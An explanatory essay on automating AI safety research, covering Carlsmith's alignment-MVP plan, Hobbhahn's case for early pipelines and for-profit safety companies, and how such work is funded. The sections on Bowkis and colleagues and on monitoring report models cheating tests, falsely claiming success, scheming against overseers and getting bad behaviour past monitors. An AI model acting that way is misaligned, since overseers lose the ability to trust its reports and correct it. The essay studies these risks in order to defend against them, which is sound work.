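# Automating AI safety research: for-profit and non-profit routes

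## What automated safety research is, and who could do it

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Safety researchers also test models for dangerous behaviour (evaluation), examine the computations inside them (interpretability) and watch what they do while they work (monitoring). Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI systems can now do some of it, and using them this way is called automated safety research. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are pursuing it, as are smaller outside organisations. These groups raise money in different ways and answer to different people, which may affect the research they do.

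### One research task, step by step

Sycophancy, for example, is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them when they are wrong. If a user says that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, a sycophantic model agrees, even though it answers "Canberra" when the user asks without giving an opinion.

A researcher who wants to reduce this starts with the earlier literature and an idea. She might collect the model's answers to neutral questions, then train it to give the same answers when a user pressures it. She writes the code to build the training examples and run the training, trains a copy of the model, and asks both versions the same test questions. When she analyzes the results, she has to check whether the new version has just learned to contradict everybody, which would also stop it from giving in. She also has to check whether it has become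 worse at other things, such as arithmetic, as can happen with this kind of training. If the improvement survives these checks, she writes it up so that other people can repeat it.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes two ways of automating such work. In pipeline automation, AI systems carry out a procedure that people designed. The researcher decides what counts as flattery and writes a few dozen sample questions with a marking scheme. A model then writes thousands more, puts them to each new chatbot on the day it comes out, and grades the answers. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that models could write large sets of test questions. In research automation, the AI system itself forms the hypothesis about why the chatbot gives in, chooses the experiment and interprets the result. When he drew the distinction,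 Hobbhahn thought people could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that the models of the time could automate research.

Some recent work falls between the two. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and assess alignment experiments with little human help. People chose the ten problems, including sycophancy, as well as the tests and the rules. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the problem in parallel. Each of the five read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper on its favourite before it had any results, which made it harder to invent reasons afterwards. A separate model inspected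 the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small chatbot for about half an hour on one graphics processor, sent it to an evaluator, and posted the score where the other agents could read it. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

That loop contains every step of the human researcher's work except an important one, deciding what to measure. For example, someone has to decide whether saying something kind about a beginner's bad poem counts as flattery. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups test design with conceptual research, the theoretical and judgement-driven work of understanding what alignment should aim for. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than running experiments, because there is no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. He also distinguishes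 research from direct alignment work, the engineering job of making a particular system more aligned. Applying the winning recipe to a public chatbot would be direct alignment work. Chen and colleagues accept a similar boundary. Their results cover failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

### What agents could do by late 2026

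The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. The figures cover AI research in general, of which safety research is a small part. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

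The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. They succeeded at 29% of jobs building the environments in which developers train and evaluate models, which is closer to a safety tester's daily work, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind their part of the company's latest models. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own staff and product, and the company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Still, the estimates fit Hobbhahn's distinction fairly well, because agents execute a good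 deal of the work, though unevenly, while people still supply most of the ideas.

### The idea since 2022

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed in *alignment mvp* to build an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and to use it to align more capable systems. People would then not have to solve the whole problem themselves. No system could attempt this at the time. The title comes from the start-up term "minimal viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

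Leike thought this was feasible because the system need not be smarter than the best human experts. Machines work faster than people and can try many things at once, and he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. People could therefore pick the best of a hundred, or a million, machine-generated ideas. He answered the worry that people might be unable to judge the proposals by arguing that the same inability would also obstruct the adoption of good proposals from humans.

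Leike's remark about money matters most for the choice of organisation. Alignment research in 2022 had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let organisations "transform compute (and thus capital) into alignment progress". Extra money buys rather little while the scarce input is a few hundred trained people, but if computing can replace some of them, it matters a great deal who can raise the money. Leike also saw a danger that a system able to speed up alignment research might be very close to one that speeds up AI progress even more. He thought machine-learning research would probably become automated anyway, in which case his project would not change the overall pace.

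In 2023, OpenAI gave a new Superalignment team four years to align superintelligent AI using a human-level automated researcher. Jan Leike defended the plan on the AXRP podcast in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines the target more precisely as an "alignment MVP", meaning AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Automated researchers could reach the expert level and still work under human supervision, with people stepping in only when they notice a problem.

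In *Research acceleration* (September 2026, followed by a November report of the same title), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this system could also serve as a safety or alignment researcher. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), its summary of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic presents its own programme as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI "begins to build itself". Outside those companies, Hobbhahn (2026), in *The case for AGI safety products*, envisages largely automated systems for evaluation, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and perhaps a reasonably capable automated research intern. He expects independent organisations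 to run such systems alongside the developers.

### Legal forms

Any organisation doing this work needs a legal form, and the form limits whom it can ask for money. American forms matter most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research each use one.

A US charity has no owners. Its board of directors controls it and, in most charities, picks its own successors. The charity may sell services and keep the surplus, but it may not distribute profits, so it has no shares to offer investors. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Carol, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum for the non-profit funding platform Manifund, puts this advantage at 59%. A donor who pays tax at 37% keeps $63 of every $100 earned but can give a charity the whole $100, which is about 59% more. She thinks a better chance of growing large can easily outweigh the tax advantage.

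Setting up a charity takes time, and a new project can avoid the delay through fiscal sponsorship. An existing charity takes the project in, receives donations on its behalf, handles the payroll and accounts, and usually keeps a percentage as a fee. In the usual arrangement the project is legally part of its sponsor, so the sponsor's board has final authority over it, though the founders may run it day to day.

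Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is the same kind of company, but its charter names a public benefit that the directors must balance against shareholders' interests. It can raise money from investors like any other company. Carol thinks the form gives directors some protection against investor pressure but contains little that would force a company to put the public benefit first.

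| Form | Who owns it | Who can fund it | What funders get back | Who can replace its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charity | Nobody | Donors, foundations, governments, customers, lenders | Donors get a tax deduction and reports, customers a service, lenders interest | Its board, which usually chooses its own members |
| Project under fiscal sponsorship | Nobody; it is part of the sponsoring charity | The same funders, through the sponsor | The same | The sponsor's board |
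| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Investors, customers, lenders, occasionally foundations | Investors get shares, and with them a claim on profits or a sale | Directors, whom the shareholders elect |
| PBC | Shareholders | The same as an ordinary company | The same as an ordinary company | Directors, whom the shareholders elect |

The last column depends on who holds the votes. Founders can keep control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. At Luthien, a small safety organisation that has chosen the PBC form, the founders' shares have seven times the usual voting rights.

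### Grants, shares and SAFEs

A grant is money for a stated purpose. The funder may ask for reports or decline to renew the grant, but has no claim on anything the organisation later earns. An equity investor buys shares in a company at an agreed price. The investor gains if the company pays dividends or if the shares later sell for more, and can lose the whole investment if the company fails. Shares usually carry votes, and large investors often negotiate a seat on the board.

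Young companies are hard to price, so many of their early investors use a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, normally when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. A SAFE usually has a cap, which is the highest valuation at which the money turns into shares. If an investor puts in $500,000 with a cap of $10 million, then in the common version they will hold at least 5% of the company just before the new investors come in. If the new investors then pay $5 million into a company valued at $20 million before their investment, they receive 20% of it, and the early investor's 5% shrinks to 4%, worth $1 million on paper. A SAFE holder has no vote until the conversion and may recover nothing if the company folds.

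Apollo Research has used several of these arrangements in under three years. It began in 2023 as a project under the charity Rethink Priorities, with eight researchers and engineers. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a PBC, because it expected more demand for its work than it could serve as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). A charity cannot give its property to private owners, so an outside firm valued the intellectual property that the new company wanted, and the company bought it at that price. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y provided seed funding, a start-up's first substantial investment, to build up a product business. Philanthropy still funds the governance work and some of the research. Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats, and another for when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to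 put the mission first.

Some founders cannot tell at the outset whether anyone will pay for the research. Hobbhahn suggests that funders cover six months of exploration and settle the terms afterwards. The money would become equity if the project becomes a company, or a donation if it becomes a non-profit.

Research is becoming more expensive as researchers use more agents. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars' worth over 220 working days. OpenAI runs those agents on its own models, but an outside organisation working the same way would have to buy most of that capacity from a developer. It could raise the money from investors, who will want a return, or from donors, who can stop giving. Alternatively, developers could keep the research in-house, where they would be studying the safety of products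 they also sell.

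## The case for automating safety research, and the main objection

The usual argument for automating safety research starts from capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. In outline:

1. AI systems are speeding up capabilities research, and will speed it up further as they improve.
2. Human safety researchers are few, and they work at human speed.
3. Safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research, because more capable systems bring dangers that earlier methods may not cover.
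4. So AI systems will have to do much of the safety research.

OpenAI's figures on its coding agents give some support to the claim that AI is speeding up capabilities research, but they count finished tasks and do not show how much faster the models improve. Leike already gave the shortage of people as one reason for automation in 2022.

The claim that safety has to keep pace is easier to dispute. A few people might be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, and they would have plenty of time if dangerous systems are still decades away or if governments agree to a long pause. Carlsmith considers these possibilities, along with using AI to develop whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that could do research at high speed. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of them. He also wants capabilities research to slow down even if automation succeeds, because rushing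 safety research while AI is improving very fast would be extremely dangerous.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems would do safety research well enough. Even someone who accepts all the premises can doubt that they would.

### Carlsmith's plan: start with what people can check

Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because people could first build an alignment MVP, the expert-level AI alignment researcher described earlier, and do the rest with its help. Building the MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and would then have a large supply of fast expert labour. They may be able to build the MVP even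 if they couldn't build the superintelligence alone.

Automating safety research may fail even though it is the better route. Perhaps no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve alignment. Developers might build an alignment MVP and then give it too little computing power or time. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train a model on and few experts to give it feedback. Somebody also has to do the tedious engineering that makes a model good at a particular job.

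Most of Carlsmith's essay, though, is about evaluation. If people can tell good alignment research from bad, they can train a model on their judgements and keep improving it. Otherwise, the model may learn to write what its reviewers like or to cheat on the tests, or it may produce work that nobody knows how to assess.

He therefore sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check, which he calls "number-go-up" research, has a clear metric. Capabilities researchers have many such metrics, including how well a model predicts internet text. Safety researchers have some too, such as how often a chatbot flatters its users. Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers used problems with clear metrics.

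The work Carlsmith calls "normal science" has no single score, but it can be checked by experiment. For instance, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more broadly. A reviewer has to judge whether the experiment was sound and what else could explain the result, and can then test each explanation's predictions with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. He thinks alignment researchers have an advantage over most scientists, because they have such good access to a model's internals and can run experiments at the speed of a computer.

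Conceptual research is the hardest to check, since reviewers can do little more than think and argue about it. In alignment, it includes working out how a future system might become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy and making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The category depends on how people can check the work, so Einstein's relativity would not count. It was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about a great deal, so Carlsmith is wary of relying on human reviewers for conceptual research. He is less sure that the work itself will be harder for AI systems to do. In 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

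His plan is to automate the measurable and experimental work first, then use the automated researchers to find better ways to check conceptual work. A reviewer can check research directly, as a physicist might check a string theory textbook for mistakes. She can also look at how it was produced, as someone who knows no physics might ask who wrote the textbook and whether other experts reviewed it. Automated researchers could run many experiments on both approaches.

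For direct checks, researchers could test methods of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, one AI argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and a judge who knows little about the subject has to choose. The researchers already know the answer, so they can count how often the judge chooses correctly and try to improve the method. Carlsmith suggests similar tests for conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. They could also ask a model to forecast events from after its training data ends.

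Researchers could study how an AI's behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones, to learn when to trust the AI that did the work. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. Researchers could also examine the model's internal computations for signs of what it is trying to do.

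The plan may look circular, because it seems to require a lot of conceptual research to build an AI that can do conceptual research. Carlsmith answers that developers would not necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. But somebody still has to judge whether good results on level 2 are enough evidence about level 3, and nobody can check that judgement directly. He accepts that the safety case for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that making it would not require major conceptual advances.

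### Hobbhahn's case for starting now

Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, argues against waiting for better models and then automating everything at once. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI turns out well, and that some of the preparation for it will take just as long. Better AI will not much shorten the months or years it takes to improve a data centre's physical security or change how a company's staff behave. A safety method that requires a large training run also needs the support of the company's leaders, who have other uses for the chips.

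Hobbhahn also expects AI systems to do much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before they can help much with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong. If safety researchers do not use each model as soon as it can help, they make less progress, and the next model is less safe than it could have been. He thinks it would be a bad plan to simply tell a future system to "solve alignment", because the instruction is too vague and because people who had not thought beforehand about how to judge the answer might be unable to tell whether it was any good.

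He would rather have pipelines in place that improve on the day a new model comes out, as coding tools do. Models already write simple question-and-answer evaluations, and the next step he describes is for them to build complex environments for testing AI agents at work. Eventually a "colony" of agents might maintain a million such scenarios day and night, with people deciding at first which dangers to test for. For red-teaming, thousands of agents could attack a model in parallel and learn its weaknesses.

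Monitoring is another of Hobbhahn's examples. The monitor is often itself a model, and to train a good one, developers need many realistic tasks where they can easily check afterwards what happened, for instance whether certain text ended up in a file. They could then train the monitor against a second model that keeps trying to get harmless stand-ins for bad behaviour past it. He thinks a developer could spend more than a million dollars on this and see steady improvement.

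The pipelines help less in other fields. In interpretability, models can label the features that researchers find inside a network, but Hobbhahn expects new approaches to be very hard to automate, because researchers have struggled for years to agree on how to judge them. He thinks scalable oversight, which Carlsmith relies on for the later stages of his plan, is also still short of ideas, so pipelines would make little difference there for now. People can prepare by writing detailed project proposals and working out how they would evaluate a new method, but this work needs human experts, who are scarce.

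Hobbhahn also suggests how a funder might pay for one such project without committing too much at the start. A small organisation receives $2.5 million as a grant or an investment. It spends $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on computing for experiments and the remaining $400,000 on a series of runs, each costing about twice as much as the last, from roughly $6,000 to $200,000. If safety improves predictably with spending, the funder pays for larger runs. Otherwise, the funder closes the organisation or tries again with a similar budget. The scheme only suits work whose results can be measured and plotted against spending, so a funder who used it everywhere would miss most conceptual research.

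### How many years could automation add?

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimated how much extra research AI could provide. He assumed that by the end of 2028 a company would build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He asked whether the company could show by then that its activities carried only a tiny risk of existential catastrophe, perhaps less than 0.25% over its lifetime.

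Greenblatt described a scenario he called quite optimistic, in which the company has a year with AI that triples the rate of research labour, then a year with AI that multiplies it by ten. The company loses half the benefit to delays in deploying the systems, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. He concluded that this would add six "effective years" of research, measured at the ordinary human pace.

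A year at triple speed adds two years of work to the usual one, and a year at ten times the speed adds nine, for a total of eleven extra years before losses. Half of that is 5.5, close to his figure of six. If the company loses a share *f* of the benefit, it gains 11 × (1 − *f*) extra years.

| Share of the benefit lost | Extra years from the 3× year | Extra years from the 10× year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
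| None | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The result depends heavily on the loss, which was a guess. Cutting it from 50% to 25% adds 2.75 years, more than the triple-speed year could provide even with no loss. Some of the loss comes from delays that people can reduce by building pipelines in advance, so the table also gives a rough idea of how much time Hobbhahn's early start might add.

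The total also depends on how long the tenfold period lasts. Greenblatt expected AI of that kind to arrive less than a year before the expert-beating system. If it arrives only six months before, and the company still loses half the benefit, the total falls to 3.25 years. He points out that nearly all the gain comes from the more powerful systems, and that the company would first need good evidence that it could trust them with the work. Without those systems, it gains only one year. He also counts labour as if it were research, although an experiment that needs a week on the company's chips still takes a week with ten times as many researchers waiting for it.

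Greenblatt put the chance that companies would meet his standard at below 20%, even with this help. But the standard is extremely demanding, and adding five or six years of research to four would still be a large gain. His numbers support automating early more than they support not automating.

### How honest AI researchers could get it wrong

Extra years of research help only if the conclusions are sound. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. Deliberate deception by the AI agents doing the research would make the problem harder, but the paper assumes that they have no hidden plan.

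In this proposal, a developer would build a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent would work with people to align its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the likelihood that the successor has no hidden aims. If that likelihood is high enough, the developer would put the successor to work, and it would help assess the next one. Over time, people would leave more of the research to the agents.

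Producing such an assessment involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. People can train a model on a task without clear criteria if they can judge the results well. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily, so they can train a model to do it. They are much worse at judging what a research result implies about a system that does not exist yet.

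This difficulty arises whenever researchers measure alignment. They cannot put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how far the results apply to the powerful system. By contrast, a capabilities researcher who wants a model to write better code can usually just test its code.

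Combining the evidence is also hard, because different papers' errors may not be independent. Suppose ten papers all indicate that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If instead all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the 20% is the chance that this theory is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 20%. A reader who treats these papers as independent will be far too confident, even if each paper's uncertainty is stated openly.

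Human researchers face both of these problems, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why automation could make them worse. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also go wrong in ways that would not occur to a person. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a secret test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. For very advanced systems, the best arguments might rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

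Agents are also more alike than people are. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Two human teams can also share assumptions, but they have at least had different experiences. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new system can do something that earlier papers assumed was impossible, every paper that relied on that assumption fails at once.

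The volume of output makes this worse. More papers contain more errors, and reviewers have less time for each paper. It also becomes harder to trace which results depend on which. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Once agents design the metrics as well as the methods, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that uses it.

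In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, and gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake harmed nobody. In alignment, a developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these hard-to-check tasks reliably the first time.

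The paper's evidence from current models shows only part of this. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. These figures show that agents misreport their work under pressure. But the companies could count the failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often agents make mistakes that nobody catches. The authors say that many errors are relatively easy to catch at present, and that they worry about harder tasks later on.

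### Remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at tasks that are hard to check. They think both have unsolved problems, but they do not tell developers to stop automating safety research.

One way is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill to carry over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design new ones well. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a flawed measure. The authors are also not much reassured by how well models write, because people judge writing fairly well even without clear criteria, so models could learn it from human feedback.

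The other way is scalable oversight. A debate, for example, might break a difficult question into parts that people find easier to judge. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that share sources of error, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine these probabilities.

The authors therefore propose research on the checking itself. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. This would show which kinds of error get through. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. They could test how well agents forecast events that tend to happen together, which takes the same skill as combining related evidence. To reduce the volume, an agent could condense a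 large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent could then try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. The more accurate its predictions, the less the summary has lost, though the original conclusions could still be wrong.

Carlsmith's essay, published a year earlier, addresses some of these points. An alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and human experts already judge one another's work. He admits that this comparison has limits, because experts usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right and have less evidence that an AI is. He also notes that companies want reliable AI for business strategy and cancer research, where good work is also hard to recognise, so they will spend a lot on better evaluation whether or not they care about safety. The resulting methods could come too late for alignment, though,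 and a bug in a safety case does more harm than one in a product.

Early generations of agents also give developers a chance to catch mistakes, which the comparison with a single final mistake leaves out. If an assessment of a fairly weak system is too optimistic, the developer may notice minor misbehaviour and correct its methods before building a dangerous one. This helps only while weaker systems fail in the same ways as later ones, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested on today's models will keep working beyond human level.

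The objection also applies to slow, careful human research, since people would have to measure the same things indirectly and combine the same kind of evidence. It is therefore a weak reason to leave safety research to humans while AI speeds up everything else. It is a much better reason to fund people and experiments that check automated research, and to be suspicious of an organisation that measures its progress by the number of results it produces.

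### Capabilities research may speed up first

Automation could also leave safety further behind if it helps capabilities researchers more. In January 2026, a forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research would speed up tenfold first. The forecaster chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to automate. The scores combine the forecaster's own ratings with those of three chatbots, and each area's result is a weighted average of its seven scores. The table shows the averages for each group.

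| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Held back by labour rather than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
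| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest for ease of automation, at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The highest-scoring safety area was testing for dangerous capabilities, at 5.93. It scored higher than one capabilities area, improvements to the main training stage of a model, which got 5.37 because each experiment needs so much computing power.

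The forecaster spent about a week on the question and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The gap between the averages is small and depends on a few judgements. Removing the factor for clear feedback would nearly close it, with safety at 5.9 and capabilities at 6.0. Removing the factor for labour and computing would widen it to more than three points. So the forecast is mostly Carlsmith's worry about checking, expressed in numbers and set against the fact that many safety experiments are cheap to run.

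One reader thought the forecast gave too little weight to the length of tasks. Developers who want AI that can do a week's work have to test it on work that takes a week, which slows them down. But researchers can study many alignment questions with tasks that take minutes or hours. If this is right, safety research could benefit earlier than the scores suggest.

The order is also partly a matter of choice. A developer could let its safety researchers use a new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities, or reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. Outsiders can't make those decisions, but they can turn vague safety problems into measurable ones, build the tools, and write down how they do their research so that models have more to learn from.

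### The same tools can speed up capabilities

An agent that can write code, run an experiment and analyse the results for a safety researcher can do the same for someone who wants a more powerful model. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had kept a proposal for a start-up in the field private for that reason. Another thought automated interpretability was especially risky, because a better understanding of how models work could help AI systems improve themselves before anyone has a sound theory of how to keep the result safe.

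Hobbhahn would deal with this by giving safety and security teams new systems first, so that defences stay months or years ahead. Carlsmith is less worried about the effect itself, because safety researchers can focus on using AI labour well once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. Companies also spend so much on capabilities that a safety group is unlikely to add much, so even a modest benefit to safety could outweigh the harm. He is more concerned that developers could use the promise of automated safety research as an excuse for building dangerous systems, or that people could become complacent and expect AI to solve the problem for them.

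His argument from scale is convincing for a small group that builds its own evaluation tools. It is less convincing for a group whose general research agent becomes popular with AI developers, because the agent's effect on capabilities becomes less negligible as the product succeeds. It hardly applies to the developers themselves, whose safety and capabilities researchers can use the same agents from the first day.

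## The case for a for-profit company

When Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a company, Hobbhahn published a personal argument for such companies. *The case for AGI safety products* claims that some tools can both earn a profit and make advanced AI safer, and that a company can usually work at the necessary scale more easily than a non-profit. Hobbhahn defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can competently carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks the argument is less clear for systems far beyond that level. He runs one of the companies he is arguing for, but he says he isn't fully confident in the argument.

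### Paying for the computing

Hobbhahn expects automated systems for evaluation, monitoring and red-teaming to achieve more as they get more computing power. In January he thought they still needed too much human help for this to work well. Extrapolating from the previous year's progress, he expected an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He thought organisations already building pipelines and dividing the work into repetitive, easily checked pieces would be the first able to do this.

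OpenAI's later figures make the lower end plausible. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $2,400 a day, $10 million would pay for a year of agents for about 19 researchers, and $100 million for about 190. A small outside group could therefore spend $10 million if its staff used agents as much as OpenAI's do. These figures don't show whether the research would be worth the money.

If a group has shown in small experiments that spending more on its method makes models predictably safer, it mainly needs money for computing, and it loses time while raising it. Hobbhahn guesses that venture investors move much faster than donors on average. In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, writing for the training organisation BlueDot, put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They point out that one young AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million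 in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety funders give in a year. A safety company would still have to persuade investors that somebody will pay for its work. Some have done so, including the interpretability company Goodfire, which raised $150 million.

Donors can be slow even when they like a project. Manifund's July 2026 essay *Don't default to nonprofit* says that charities usually go three to twelve months between fundraising rounds. Austin, one of its co-authors, says two of Manifund's own projects lost weeks or months to what he calls "funder chicken", in which each funder asks why the other one isn't paying. Venture investors compete to invest in promising companies, so they have a reason to decide quickly.

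Hobbhahn thinks donors would ideally fund large automated projects that mainly produce research, while investors would fund those with a clear business case.

### Whether today's tools will help with later systems

A company tends to improve whatever its customers pay for, so Hobbhahn's argument depends on whether work on today's systems and problems also helps with later, more dangerous ones. If too little of that work transfers, he thinks turning the research into a product is a distraction.

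Hobbhahn expects the AI that can automate AI research to be a larger version of current systems, with better memory and much more training on long tasks. If so, many of today's tools should remain useful. Software for running evaluations depends little on the design of the model it tests. A monitor can read the code and commands that an agent sends to other programs, and he expects these to stay readable even if the model's written reasoning does not. Computer security often depends more on what a system can access than on how it works inside. He adds that none of this should convince someone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory.

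Methods developed for one problem also have to work on others. Few businesses worry that their AI is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), but many want to stop it from leaking private information. Hobbhahn thinks developers could easily adapt a well-calibrated monitor from one kind of failure to another. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also restrict a misaligned AI. A company with many customers can see common failures often, so it can test and improve its methods much faster than a researcher who studies only rare ones.

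But a model that leaks a password by accident is not trying to fool the monitor. Jai Dhyani, who founded Luthien on a similar theory, made this point in his review of the project on his page *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*. He thought everyday failures and scheming shared a structure, but that a scheming AI would work against its overseers much more actively. A monitor could get very good at catching accidental failures and still miss deliberate ones. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious case for a safety product, but he wrote in January that nobody had verified this in practice.

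Apollo Research has since become more cautious about what it can learn from current models. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations cannot show what the next generation of models will do, and that aligning future models will probably be much harder. Tools for running tests may still be useful for future models even if the results don't carry over. But a company cannot infer from its current customers' satisfaction that its product is ready for more dangerous systems.

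### Who would buy safety

Hobbhahn expects that AI will take over a growing part of the economy and that the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe and secure. He compares this with IT security, which by his estimate is about 5 to 10% the size of the IT market. If businesses spent $500 billion a year on AI agents, safety companies would take in $25 billion to $50 billion at the same proportion. He accepts that the proportion could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only obstacle to using very capable systems.

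*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a 2026 post, argues that such a market might grow as lawsuits and fines push companies to spend on AI safety, just as expensive breaches led them to spend heavily on cybersecurity. It gives the example of xAI, which restricted its Grok chatbot's image generation after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised pictures of real people. The victims of such pictures can complain or sue. But if an AI sabotages safety research, people may not notice until it is too late, so lawsuits put less pressure on companies to prevent the dangers that most concern Hobbhahn.

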